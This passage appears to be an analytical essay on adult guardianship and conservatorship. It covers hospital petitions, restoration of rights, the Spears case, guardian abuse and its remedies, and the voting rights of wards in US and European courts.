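The case for guardianship is strongest in hospital. A woman with advanced dementia, for example, may have recovered from pneumonia but be unable to say where she is. She can't go home alone, and she has no family to accept a nursing-home place for her, so she stays on the ward until somebody can lawfully sign for her. Preserving her legal agency would not help her, because she cannot use it. *Prolonged Hospitalization and Adverse Events in Veterans Awaiting Guardianship* (2025), a study of patients in the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, starts from the premise that such patients often remain in hospital for a long time while they wait for a guardian.

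In March 2026 the VA and the Justice Department agreed to let VA lawyers petition state courts to appoint guardians, who would not be VA employees. The VA said that about 700 veterans in its facilities could not make their own medical decisions and had no family or legal representative (Iyer and Todd, 2026, *New VA-DOJ agreement on guardianship could put homeless veterans at risk*). Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law objected that veterans remain in hospital because there are too few services and homes, and she feared that hospitals would use guardians to discharge them to places they had not chosen. Both accounts may be right about different patients. A guardian can accept a nursing-home bed for a veteran, but if no suitable bed is available, the veteran loses his rights without getting better housing.

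The most detailed recent evidence comes from the University of Michigan, where Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues (2026) examined the records of patients over 60 for whom the university's hospital had sought guardians between 2019 and 2024. Michigan Medicine's summary, *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (2026), gives the main finding: patients throughout the group were highly vulnerable, especially those given professional guardians. Kornicki's *The Hospital Pipeline* (2026) gives more of the figures. Because she campaigns against guardianship, her numbers deserve more weight than her commentary.

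By her account, 211 patients lived long enough to receive a guardian. Slightly more than half got someone they knew, and the rest got a professional, who doesn't need a licence in Michigan. On average, patients had been in the hospital for a month when it filed the petition. That delay partly answers the worry about hasty assessments, since many infections clear up within a month. Two-thirds of the guardianships began as temporary, and a quarter were permanent from the start. Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, but only 20 per cent went back.

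The last figure can't prove Kornicki's claim that hospitals feed people into a machine. These patients had spent weeks in hospital and could no longer make their own decisions, and many would have gone to a nursing home whoever decided for them. A fairer test would compare them with equally ill patients in states where relatives may decide without going to court. Michigan gives relatives no such automatic power, so some of these guardianships may exist only because the patient had never signed a form naming a medical decision-maker. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (2026) therefore urges adults to name one while they still can.

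More troublingly, Kornicki also found that patients with no education beyond high school were more likely to get a full guardianship than a limited one. These patients may have been sicker, but courts may also take more care over patients who seem educated. We can't assume the first explanation without checking how severe each patient's illness was.

### California's wider law

California has a separate conservatorship for people with severe mental illness, which lasts a year and lets a conservator take charge of treatment. It used to cover only people who could not feed, clothe or house themselves because of severe mental illness or chronic alcoholism. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 43, extended it to people who cannot secure their own safety or medical care, and to people incapacitated by severe drug addiction. Families hoped the law would bring relatives in from the street, while disability rights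 groups expected widespread forced medication.

So far neither has happened. For *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (2026), CalMatters asked the 25 most populous counties for the number of people under these conservatorships just before the law took effect locally and the current number. Nineteen supplied figures, mostly for September 2026, and in most of them the number had hardly changed. It rose by 2 per cent in Orange County and fell by 1 per cent in Santa Barbara County. KQED republished the article as *Few Get Long-Term Help Under New State Conservatorship Law* (2026).

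These totals could hide some changes, because each new conservatorship cancels out one that has ended. Many counties also waited until January 2026 to apply the law. Some counties said that better voluntary services had persuaded more patients to accept care. Roger Niello, a state senator who co-wrote the law, blamed a shortage of money for treatment, and disability advocates agree with him at least that more facilities would lead to more conservatorships. The law's wider definition makes more people eligible for conservatorship but doesn't provide the beds or staff to treat them.

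The same article describes Tony Pereyra, who had schizophrenia. The antipsychotic clozapine had let him hold a job and live independently for about fifteen years. In 2024 his mother fell ill, and he stopped taking it. He attacked his parents in March 2025, spent several months in locked facilities under a temporary conservatorship, and returned to his flat still without clozapine. His mother, Annis, begged the county to make him take it. Police shot and killed him during a crisis in February 2026. She believes a longer conservatorship could have saved his life. Nobody can know, but her belief is reasonable given how well he had done on the drug. She said he could not recognise that he needed the medicine, so his refusal was part of the illness.

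### Why it is hard to leave

Annis Pereyra's argument creates a problem for wards who have recovered. Suppose the electrician's confusion came largely from a sleeping pill, and a new doctor stops it. He now thinks clearly and wants his rights back. He may sound unable to recognise his own illness if he insists that nothing is wrong with him, and paranoid if he accuses his daughter of stealing, since people with dementia often make that accusation falsely. A judge has to look at the daughter's accounts to find out whether the accusation is true.

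The uniform act makes restoration fairly easy in theory. A letter from the ward can prompt a hearing. He may choose his own lawyer, and the court must appoint one if he has none. Once he produces some credible evidence for ending the guardianship, the court must end it unless someone proves that the original grounds still exist. Elsewhere he may bear more of the burden of proof. According to an issue brief from the Administration for Community Living, a federal agency, whoever petitions to end a guardianship must produce evidence of capacity, and courts usually rely on clinical statements and on how the ward speaks and behaves in court.

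An assessment costs money, and the electrician's daughter controls his money. Like the Florida widow, he may also be unable to hire a lawyer. In many states, a guardian who opposes the ward in good faith can charge her legal costs to his estate, so he may pay for both sides. Some guardians support restoration, and a few file the petition themselves, but the electrician should not need his daughter's goodwill to challenge her power over him.

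He also cannot show on his own that he would manage without his daughter as guardian, because good and bad results both seem to support her. If his bills are paid and his kitchen is safe, she can say that the guardianship is working, and if he wastes his pocket money, she can say that he needs a guardian. The court could test whether he can manage by returning one power at a time. It might give him a bank account with a month's expenses in it and look at the statements after six months. If he had paid his own bills, that would be evidence that he could do so without his guardian.

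The American Bar Association's *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship Research & Recommendations*, by Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy (2017), combines a survey of state law with research in court records and contains the first data on restoration from more than one state. The researchers found only 275 cases of termination in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year, according to the Administration for Community Living. It is unclear whether this is too low, because nobody knows how many wards those states had or how many had recovered. Most dementia does not improve, so even a perfect system would restore rights to few wards who have it. The study also concluded that some wards "may never have needed the guardianship in the first place", as quoted in Financial Advisor's *Adults Under Guardianship Should Have Chance To Regain Rights, ABA Says*. Those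 wards should not have to show recovery to regain their rights, because the mistake was made at the original hearing.

Newer data from the Legal Services Corporation track state filing rates from 2016 to 2023, but they combine new and reopened cases and do not show how many wards regained their rights. In Iowa, Swenson found that 28 per cent of open guardianships had lasted more than ten years and another 26 per cent between five and ten. A sample of open cases overrepresents long guardianships, because short ones are more likely to have closed already. The Iowa figures still show that a person placed under guardianship may have someone else making their decisions for a decade or more.

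### Britney Spears

By early 2008 the singer Britney Spears, then 26, had been in hospital twice within a month for psychiatric care. On 1 February a Los Angeles court put her under a temporary conservatorship. Her father, Jamie Spears, took control of her personal affairs and, with a lawyer, of her money. She tried to hire her own lawyer, but the court decided she lacked the capacity to do so and appointed one for her. In October the court made the conservatorship permanent.

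Over the next decade she released albums, toured the world and performed for four years in Las Vegas. Her father's side maintained that the arrangement had rescued her from ruin, and her finances did recover under it. Her career alone did not prove that she could manage her affairs, because performing and understanding a contract take different skills, but it should have prompted the court to look into whether she could. In 2016 she told a court investigator that she wanted the conservatorship to end, according to a report that The New York Times obtained five years later. The investigator called for a path to independence but recommended keeping the conservatorship for the time being. The investigator cited her complicated finances, susceptibility to influence and intermittent drug problems, though some of these problems are common among rich entertainers who have no conservator.

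Spears told the judge in open court on 23 June 2021 that the conservatorship was abusive and that she had not known she could petition to end it. If so, her court-appointed lawyer had not told her about this option in thirteen years. In July Judge Brenda Penny let her choose her own lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, who set about removing her father, Jamie Spears, as conservator. In September Jamie Spears himself asked the court to end the conservatorship, and the judge suspended him later that month.

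Judge Penny ended the conservatorship on 12 November 2021, four months after Spears had gained a lawyer of her choice. By then nobody opposed ending it, and the judge did not require a new psychiatric evaluation. Unlike most wards, Spears also had a fortune and an international campaign by her fans.

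## How often do guardians abuse adults, and why do courts miss it?

Nobody knows how many American wards have complaints like Britney Spears's, because nobody knows how many wards there are. The usual figures, 1.3 million adults with open cases and $50 billion in assets under court supervision, are estimates by the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves state judges. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2022) trace the history of these estimates in *Literature Review of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*. In 2011 the centre projected 1.5 million adults using data from only four states, the ones that could tell adult guardianships apart from other cases. It warned that the true number might be below one million or above three million. In 2016 it published the current figures, along with an estimate of 176,000 new cases in 2015. The totals for people and money are also based on data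 from a handful of states, as Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group for older Americans, points out.

The two case counts from 2016 are at least consistent with each other. If about as many guardianships end each year as begin, the counts imply that an average guardianship lasts a little over seven years. That is plausible, given that more than half of the open cases in Iowa had lasted longer than five years. But both estimates come from the same organisation, and they could be badly wrong even though they agree.

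To compute an abuse rate, researchers would also have to count the wards whose guardians abuse them, which is even harder. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* explains that some courts record new filings but not open cases, mix adults with children, or keep no count of the guardians they remove for misconduct. Complaints can also go uninvestigated because each agency leaves them to another. Adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, may leave a guardian alone because they assume the court approves of his actions. Police may treat the same conduct as a civil dispute, and the court may not refer it to either of them. A ward with dementia may not notice a theft at all.

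Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what to count as abuse. Minnesota's professional auditors grade conservators' accounts from 1 to 4, where 4 means a "concern of loss". Researchers followed 139 cases with the worst grade over three years and found that only one professional conservator had a conviction for financial exploitation. They then widened the definition to include criminal charges, a judge's finding of loss, an order to repay, or repayment without an order. By that definition, 31 of the 139 cases (22 per cent) involved exploitation. The auditors already distrusted these accounts, so 22 per cent is far too high for conservatorships in general. Counting only convictions surely gives too low a figure, because prosecutors are reluctant to charge a ward's relatives.

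### What investigators have found

The Associated Press came closest to a national survey in 1987, when it sent 67 reporters to courts in all fifty states and the District of Columbia, where they examined more than 2,200 guardianship files. They found some good guardians, but also courts that imposed guardianship on little evidence and then failed to watch for theft and neglect. Kornicki (2026), in *1987. 2001. 2004. 2024*, reports that the AP found that in upstate New York counties, the person whose rights were at stake attended the hearing in only 5 of 119 cases, and guardians filed accounts every 21 months on average, though the law required them every year.

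The files show that judges had little chance of noticing abuse, but not how much abuse there was, because these numbers describe procedure. A guardian whose ward was absent from court may still be devoted, and one who steals from a ward can still file accounts on time. The files are also nearly forty years old, and every state has changed its guardianship law since.

A more recent review in Texas suggests that the paperwork is still poor. Court specialists checked more than 55,000 cases and found that 40 per cent lacked current reports. In 5,261 cases, nearly one in ten, the ward had died and the guardian had not told the judge, so the court was not following these wards closely enough to know whether they were eating properly.

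In 2010 Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether abuse by guardians was widespread, but GAO could not determine the answer. It collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, going back twenty years, and looked closely at 20 closed cases. In those cases guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims, an average of about $34,000 per victim. The guardians included a taxi driver, a social worker, two accountants and a public guardian's office. Six of the cases led to prison terms.

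Investigators chose the 20 cases because each had ended in a conviction, a settlement, a plea agreement or a finding of liability. Cases chosen this way help explain how guardians steal, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. The GAO warned against treating the allegations as proof of a widespread problem. In 2016 it examined eight more cases and still called the extent of abuse unknown.

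Judges who handle guardianships tend to think abuse is rare. In interviews for a national conference in 2021, none of nine judges called it prevalent, though almost all of them could describe at least one case. Two-thirds of the state courts that answered an earlier survey had acted against at least one guardian in the previous three years. Only 7 per cent of these cases ended with a conviction. Judges have more experience of ordinary guardianships than journalists do, but they see only the abuse that somebody reports to them.

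The worst known offenders were professionals with many wards. April Parks, a paid guardian in Las Vegas, put her clients in unacceptable homes, charged them unreasonable fees and kept their families and friends away. Prosecutors charged her with more than 250 felony counts. In Ohio, Paul Kormanik served as guardian for more than 400 people before he pleaded guilty to theft and tampering with records. If he worked 2,000 hours a year, he had about five hours for each ward. Courts kept appointing him, although they could have worked out how little time he had.

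It is unclear whether professionals are more dangerous than relatives, because court decisions and news stories point in different directions. Teaster and colleagues reviewed seven years of published court decisions and found 114 that involved alleged misconduct in a guardianship. Family members were responsible for most of it. Leaving out appeals that the courts dismissed, only one private professional guardian appeared among the 91 non-criminal cases. But in 22 news articles from 2015 and 2016 about financial exploitation by guardians, most of the culprits were not related to the ward. Both sources are skewed, since few families can afford an appeal and a daughter who drains her mother's savings seldom makes the news. Still, an abusive professional can harm hundreds of people, compared with usually one for a relative.

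### Rich wards and poor wards

Most guardians who charge for their work take their fees from the ward's estate. They therefore have an incentive to choose a ward whose house and investments can pay them for years over one who lives on a small disability payment and cannot pay at all. The same incentive drew guardians to the oil-rich Osage people of Oklahoma a century ago. It also leaves poor people waiting for a guardian even when everyone agrees that they need one.

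In New York, adults who need a guardian but have no family or friends to take on the role are called "the unbefriended". ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in 2024 that the state's courts did little or nothing to oversee guardians, and that some guardians gave this group substandard care or exploited them. The reporters were looking for failures, so we can't estimate the rate of abuse from their cases. Their findings led the state's attorney general to investigate several guardianship providers and the court system to appoint a special counsel to make reforms.

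About 30,000 New Yorkers need guardians. Project Guardianship, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue, estimates that the state lacks guardians for at least 1,500 people. A bill called the Good Guardianship Act would have provided $15 million a year for nonprofit guardians, up from the $1 million the state spends mainly on a telephone hotline. If the $15 million all went to those 1,500 people, it would come to $10,000 each per year. The bill's Assembly sponsor expected it to pass and said that nobody opposed it. It passed the Senate but not the Assembly before the legislature adjourned in June 2026, according to the Center for Elder Law & Justice's *2026 End of Legislative Session Summary* (2026). Its supporters plan to try again in 2027.

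Public guardians remove the fee incentive, but their offices still need money. Colorado created its Office of Public Guardianship in 2017 for people without savings or relatives. Lawmakers expected donors to give it $1.7 million, but it raised about $2,000 in two years. Colorado Politics' *A new day?* reports that after the state began to fund the office from court fees, most of its guardians left within a year and its largest hospital partner stopped referring patients. More than two dozen of the first 80 clients died in the office's first three years.

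Most of those who died were old and frail, though a few were in their twenties or thirties. The office released so little about them that outsiders cannot judge whether better guardians would have kept any of them alive. A fair comparison would set them against similar patients who had no public guardian. The office hired a new director in November 2025, and a nonprofit that had been taking its cases says working with it is now much better.

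### How a judge can approve a conflict of interest

In most guardianships, the judge learns about the ward from the guardian's reports. The guardian also chooses who provides the ward's care and may control who can visit her. These powers are convenient when the guardian is honest, because one person arranges everything and explains it to the court, but a dishonest guardian can use them to control what the judge learns.

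CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* (2026) examines six cases in Ventura County, California. Angelique Friend, a professional conservator, often hired her husband as her lawyer and hired his company, Townsgate, to care for her clients at home. From 2019 to 2025 the couple took in about $3 million from these six cases, of which $2.7 million went to Townsgate. When clients could no longer afford or use care at home, Friend moved them to cheaper facilities and sold their houses, with the court's approval.

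Friend replied that she had followed the law, disclosed the connection and acted in her clients' interests. She had often told the court about it, but CalMatters found at least two instances when she had not disclosed that her husband owned the company. California's court rules discourage such arrangements but let a judge approve one that serves the ward's interests. Judge Roger Lund approved all the payments. When one family objected in 2022, he recalled hearing that the couple tended to charge market rates or slightly less, and said this was enough for the court.

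The six cases show that a conflict of interest can last for years after the judge has heard about it. The reporters chose the cases because of that conflict, so they cannot be used to estimate how many California conservators hire their relatives. The county stopped requiring transcripts of these hearings in 2022, so it is hard to find out what questions, if any, the judge asked. The record shows no objection from any ward's lawyer.

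The state also licenses conservators through its Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, whose code forbids even the appearance of a conflict. A bureau spokesperson would not tell CalMatters whether Friend had broken the code, and said the court was in a better position to judge. Friend pointed out that the bureau had renewed her licence every year, so she could cite its approval as evidence of good conduct even though the bureau was relying on the court.

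The county moved Judge Lund to family court weeks after CalMatters sent its questions. His successor ruled that Friend had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her attorney at her clients' expense. According to CalMatters (2026), he ordered her to stop hiring her husband and Townsgate. The law had not changed, so outcomes for wards in Ventura County had depended on which judge they got.

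Relatives are often the only other people who know what is going on, and a guardian can explain away their complaints. CalMatters' *‘A false front’* (2026) describes the conservatorship of Nancy Encarnacion, who was 83 when she moved into assisted living. Her relatives told the court that her conservator, Leyla Zabih, had hired an unlicensed contractor to remodel Encarnacion's house. Zabih denied it and portrayed the family as meddling, then admitted a few months later that they were right. A judge cannot simply believe the relatives, because some families do meddle and some want the inheritance, but the judge in this case could have asked to see the contractor's licence.

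The family and Zabih eventually settled, with Zabih agreeing to resign and the family agreeing not to report her to the bureau. The bureau's rules forbid licensed conservators from making such a deal, but the judge approved it anyway. A family looking Zabih up afterwards would have found no sign of the dispute in her published statements.

### When the money runs out

An invented example shows how much a conflict of interest can cost. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has $300,000 in savings and an income of $3,000 a month. Her care costs $12,000 a month, which is what a wife paid for her husband's care in *Conservatorship of Bower*, a 2016 California appeal decision. The guardian bills ten hours a month at $150 an hour, and a lawyer bills two and a half hours at $400, so their fees come to $2,500 a month. All the numbers except the cost of care are assumptions, and the example leaves out interest,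 tax, inflation and the value of her house.

| Arrangement | Care per month | Fees or theft per month | Savings lost per month | Money runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter pays the bills for free | $12,000 | $0 | $9,000 | month 34 |
| A guardian hires an unrelated care company | $12,000 | $2,500 | $11,500 | month 27 |
| A guardian hires her husband's company, which supplies 25 per cent more hours than necessary | $15,000 | $2,500 | $14,500 | month 21 |
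| No guardian, and a nephew steals $7,000 a month | $12,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 | month 19 |

An honest guardian uses up the woman's savings seven months sooner than her daughter would. The guardian with a conflict of interest uses them up six months sooner still, although her husband's company charges the same hourly price as its competitors. Judge Lund's test would not detect the problem, because it considers the price of an hour of care and ignores the number of hours. (The extra hours belong to the example and are not an allegation about Townsgate.)

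By the time the woman's savings run out, the guardian has charged about $31,000 for her own work, and her husband's company has billed about $310,000. Courts usually pay close attention to guardians' fees, but halving this guardian's fee would make the savings last only about a month longer. A judge would do better to ask an independent nurse how much care the woman needs.

### Protection from relatives and swindlers

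The last row of the table shows the best defence of guardianship, which is that many wards have a guardian because someone was already stealing from them. A nephew who takes $7,000 a month uses up the woman's money sooner than either guardian does. On these assumptions, the honest guardian leaves her better off financially if she prevents the theft of more than $2,500 a month, and even the guardian with a conflict of interest does if she prevents more than $5,500.

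Some evidence also supports the defence. In a study of confirmed abuse reports from selected counties in six states, researchers found 102 people who had abused an older adult while holding formal power to act for them. Ninety held a power of attorney, a document in which a person chooses someone to act for her without involving a court. Seven managed government benefits, and only five were guardians. Of 181 news stories about the financial exploitation of older people, 22 concerned guardians and 124 concerned relatives or carers with no such formal role.

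These counts do not prove that a guardian is safer than an agent under a power of attorney. Far more people probably have agents than have guardians, so agents would outnumber guardians on the list even if they were individually more honest. The study also left out people in nursing homes, where many wards live, and protective services may have dropped complaints against guardians because they assumed a court was dealing with them. The figures do show that abolishing guardianship would not prevent most abuse of older people and would remove one way of stopping it.

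New York's commission on court-appointed guardians and other fiduciaries reported in 2005 that most appointments were uncontroversial, involved small estates and gave vulnerable people help they badly needed. That is probably still true. But a guardian appointed to stop a nephew from stealing his aunt's money needs only enough power to take over her bank account, not the power to decide who visits her or to hire the guardian's own husband.

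### Which remedies work

Audits have the best evidence behind them. More than a fifth of the accounts that Minnesota's auditors picked out involved exploitation, broadly defined, and the Texas review found thousands of dead wards whom the courts had listed as living. In both programmes, trained staff found problems that judges had missed. Audits also seem likely to deter guardians from stealing, though this is unproven.

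Audits are much less useful against neglect, which seldom shows up in bank statements. Over three years, protective services in Virginia confirmed mistreatment by 20 guardians, all of them relatives or friends of the ward. Nineteen of the cases were neglect. Virginia may have found these guardians because, unusually, its protective services also read guardians' reports. To find neglect, someone has to see the ward in person, and a national conference on guardianship recommended regular visits and a yearly court review with the ward present. The case for visits rests mostly on common sense, since nobody has measured how much abuse they prevent.

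Friends and relatives can do some of this work without pay if guardians let them visit. A relative who visits every Sunday will notice a bedsore long before the annual report is due. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to make such visits easier and sent it to the governor (Palumbo, 2026, *Senator Palumbo Authored Guardianship Reform Bill Clears Both Chambers*).

Licensing has a weaker record. California created its licensing bureau after a 2005 *Los Angeles Times* series exposed self-dealing by conservators. Reporters reviewed more than 2,400 cases for the series, according to *Broken trust* (Kornicki, 2026). In April 2026 the bureau had one employee to oversee nearly 900 licensed fiduciaries. It received 174 complaints in 2025 and has revoked five licences since 2022. When it suspends or removes a licence, it does so more than two years after the complaint, on average.

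Such delays can harm clients, as in the case of Donna Bogdanovich, who managed a trust for a disabled man named Vinyasi. He complained to the bureau in June 2019 that she was not paying his rent. A year earlier, someone had warned the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts, but it closed that complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. Vinyasi says he became homeless. Police arrested Bogdanovich only after another victim went to them in 2022. She later entered a no-contest plea to charges that she had taken upwards of $160,000 of Vinyasi's money, as well as more than $1 million belonging to other clients.

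She kept control of her cases even after her arrest. A court suspended her licence within weeks, but that did not remove her from any cases, because a conservator's court appointments are separate from her licence. The bureau's records still listed her as managing 24 cases and $2.8 million while she was in jail. A 2021 law would require courts to tell the bureau when they punish a licensed conservator, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it, which it has not yet done.

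Elsewhere, licensing bodies also discipline few guardians. The Center for Guardianship Certification, which certifies guardians nationally, received 69 complaints between 2012 and 2021 and revoked six certificates. That could mean certified guardians behave well, or that few wards know where to complain. Michigan's House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to license professional guardians. Kelly Breen, a legislator who voted for most of the package, objected that it did not provide properly for investigations or enforcement (*Breen Votes for Guardianship Licensure Package*, EIN Presswire, 2026), and California's experience supports her objection. Licensing also does nothing about family guardians, who don't usually need a licence.

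A guardian buys a bond when she takes the post, and if she steals, the bonding company repays the estate up to a fixed amount. Roman magistrates demanded similar security. Victims recovered money in only four of the GAO's 20 cases, so a bond would have helped many of the others. But a bond pays out only after somebody has proved a loss, and it does not help a ward who dies of neglect.

A lawyer helps a ward only if the lawyer is willing to object. There is no record of a ward's lawyer objecting in the six Ventura County cases, whereas Spears's conservatorship ended soon after she could choose her own lawyer. One celebrity's case is weak evidence, but a lawyer who relies on the same judge for his next appointment has a reason to keep quiet about a guardian that judge has approved. Courts should therefore let wards choose their own lawyers whenever they can express a choice.

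## Can adults be protected without losing the vote and the right to decide?

A guardian cannot protect a ward's savings unless the ward loses some control over them, because otherwise she could still sign them away. Taking away her vote does not protect her in the same way, because nobody can use her ballot to take her house, and a foolish vote does her no harm. But a Los Angeles judge who gave a mother conservatorship over her son Greg in 2005 also took away his right to vote. The mother says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Thousands lose right to vote under incompetence laws* (2018) that she had "wanted to protect him".

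### Who can vote under guardianship

Federal law lets each state decide whether people lose the vote because of mental incapacity, as Godar (2026) explains in *Disenfranchisement Creep*. According to the Center for American Progress' *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, nine states bar people under guardianship from voting: Arizona, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia. Another nine do not restrict their voting: Colorado, Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Michigan, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Vermont. Most other states remove the vote only if a court finds that the individual lacks the capacity to vote.

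Virginia is about to leave the first group. Under its old constitution, anyone whom a court found incapacitated lost the vote, whatever the kind of incapacity. In November 2026 voters approved an amendment that takes the vote only from people whom a court has found "to lack the capacity to understand the act of voting", as the Virginia Department of Elections' *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 3* puts it. About 55 or 56 per cent voted yes, according to unofficial results in Potomac Local's *How local voters decided the constitutional amendments* (2026). The result is weak evidence of what Virginians think about wards, because the same question also restored the vote to people leaving prison. Mother Jones' *A 124-year-old voting ban designed to silence Black Virginians is finally gone* (2026) covers only the change for prisoners.

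The old rule was harsh because Virginia's judges rarely granted anything less than full guardianship. The Center for American Progress reports that an average of 96 per cent of the guardianships granted between 2015 and 2021 were full. Courts granted more than 4,000 guardianships in that period and restored the rights of ten people. The amendment doesn't set a standard of proof for the new finding, though a bill listed by Open States (2025) proposed clear and convincing evidence. Reform has mostly stalled in other states. Fifteen state and federal bills between 2023 and 2025 would have expanded wards' voting rights, but none passed.

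### Three women in Maine

Maine's constitution barred people "under guardianship for reasons of mental illness" from voting. Three women, identified as Jane, Jill and June Doe, challenged the ban in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001).

Jane and Jill both had bipolar disorder. In the week before the November 2000 election, each asked a probate judge to let her vote, and nobody opposed either request. Jane's judge agreed, but Jill's, in another county, refused the same day because he thought the constitution required it. A third woman, June, had earned a high school diploma while under guardianship. When her psychiatrist went through the ballot with her, she wanted to skip some questions because she didn't know enough about them.

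The federal judge struck down the ban. It violated the women's right to due process because nobody had warned them that they would lose the vote under guardianship, so they had no chance to argue against it. It also violated equal protection. Both sides accepted that Maine could require voters to understand "the nature and effect" of voting, but the state went by diagnosis and did not check for that understanding. It excluded Jill and June, whose psychiatrists said they understood, while it let people under guardianship for intellectual disability or senility vote without asking whether they did.

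The ruling did not bar states from taking the vote away from someone whom a court has individually found unable to understand voting. The clause no longer has legal force, but it remains in Maine's constitution because voters in 2023 rejected its removal by 53 per cent to 47, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 8*.

### Kiss, Rosenlind and M.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2010 in the case of Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression who was under partial guardianship. The Hungarian court that ordered the guardianship noted that he looked after himself adequately but sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive. Kiss accepted the guardianship and wanted its protection, but before the 2006 election he discovered that it had automatically taken away his right to vote, which he could regain only by giving up that protection.

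In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), Kiss challenged Hungary's ban on voting by people under guardianship, which covered 0.75 per cent of Hungarians of voting age. Hungary compared wards with children, whom states exclude by age without testing anyone. Kiss replied that testing every child would be an unreasonable burden, whereas a judge already examines every adult ward. This is a good answer, and it explains why an age limit can be fair when a ban on wards is not. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It accepted that a state may want voters who can make "conscious and judicious decisions", but not that it may exclude everyone under partial guardianship regardless of ability. Gianello explains that Hungary has since ended automatic disqualification and left the decision to a court.

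Two judgments in 2021 went the other way. Martin Rosenlind, a Dane, lived in his own flat, worked at a reception desk and followed the news every morning and evening. He had asked for a guardian because he found money difficult, and in 2009 a court removed his legal capacity to stop him running up more debt. This meant he could not vote in the 2015 parliamentary election. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation and did not require a separate assessment of his ability to vote. It reasoned that Denmark disqualified only people who had lost their legal capacity by an individual ruling, about 0.046 per cent of the voting-age population, and that the Danish parliament and courts had considered the rule carefully.

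This reasoning is hard to accept. The court orders against Kiss and Rosenlind both cited trouble with money, which has little to do with choosing a candidate, and the number of other people affected is irrelevant to either man's ability to choose one. The judges themselves found it difficult to justify a 2016 Danish law that let people like Rosenlind vote for the European Parliament but not for the Danish parliament. The United Nations' *European Court of Human Rights' ruling to remove voting rights* (2021) quotes UN disability experts calling the judgment "a major, but hopefully temporary, disappointment".

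The Spanish case is harder. Maria del Mar Caamaño Valle asked a court to extend her guardianship of her daughter M., who was about to turn 18, but to let M. keep the right to vote. The judge removed that right because he found that M. was very easily influenced and did not understand what a vote would do. An appeal court put her intellectual ability at that of a child between six and eight. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision because the Spanish courts had examined M. herself. The judges ruled six to one, according to ROL Platform's *Disenfranchisement of mentally incompetent persons*. Anyone who accepts functional tests for other decisions will find it hard to reject this result.

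The European Court of Human Rights still rejects automatic voting bans on everyone under partial guardianship, as in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), but several countries have gone further than it requires. M. already had her vote back when she lost her case, because Spain had abolished all disqualification for disability in December 2018 and cancelled the existing court orders. Germany and France followed in 2019. Germany's constitutional court objected that the German ban depended on chance, because a person with severe dementia lost the vote if a court had appointed someone to handle all her affairs but kept it if she had signed a power of attorney in time.

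### Arguments over the vote

The usual argument for barring people under guardianship from voting is that they lack competence. But no state tests the competence of other adults, a point also made in the debate over votes at 16. According to Fair Elections Center's *Inconsistent and arbitrary competency laws restrict voter access for individuals with disabilities*, judges in conservatorship hearings may ask people to show a knowledge of politics that nobody demands of the general public. Applied consistently, the argument for a ban leads towards rule by the competent, which the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship.

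A state could instead set a very low bar, such as knowing that marking a ballot helps choose who governs. This would be fair but achieve little, because people who don't know that seldom try to vote. A higher bar would exclude more people, including some voters like June Doe.

Another argument for barring wards from voting is that helpers will commit fraud. A care-home worker could fill in forty ballots, and nobody would find out unless a resident or a relative complained. The risk is real, but barring wards is a poor remedy because many confused care-home residents have no guardian and keep their votes. The National Disability Rights Network's *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* quotes commentators who doubt that such laws protect elections from fraud. France's 2019 reform addresses the risk more directly by stopping wards from giving a proxy vote to their professional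 guardian or to staff of the home where they live.

Honest influence on voters is harder to deal with than fraud. Tomas Strøbye, the other Danish applicant, complained in a written statement that for years he had to share a single vote with his mother and guardian, although they did not always agree about politics. He wrote the statement while another person supported his hand. Controlled tests of this method, known as facilitated communication, have repeatedly found that the helper produces the words, usually without realising it. Strøbye's views may be entirely his own, but an election official would have no way to know.

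Judge Paul Lemmens, who dissented in the Spanish case, suggested that a trusted person could vote on M.'s behalf. He took the idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who proposed it for people with profound cognitive disabilities. It would formally preserve "one person, one vote", but M.'s mother would in practice have two votes.

Lemmens was much more persuasive about equal standing. He wrote that Spain had made M. "a second-class citizen" by barring her from voting. Rosenlind similarly told a Danish court that he felt like an outcast. This argument applies whether or not wards vote well. Hardly any voter changes the result of an election, but the right to vote also gives people official recognition that their interests count. M. may not have noticed the insult, but other people with her disability surely would.

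Wards also need votes because they depend on the state more than most people do. Legislators decide whether courts can afford auditors and whether care homes get inspectors, and they risk little by neglecting people who can't vote them out. Lemmens agreed with the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that disqualification removes any chance disabled people have of shaping the policies that directly affect their lives. The argument is weaker for very small groups. Denmark's disqualified wards could not have swung an election, and their relatives could vote with their interests in mind. But the Strasbourg judges treated the group's small size as a reason to tolerate the ban, which is odd because a small group already has trouble getting attention. Courts can also extend a ban on wards to other people, as Arizona's supreme court did in 1928 to keep Native Americans from voting.

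### Article 12

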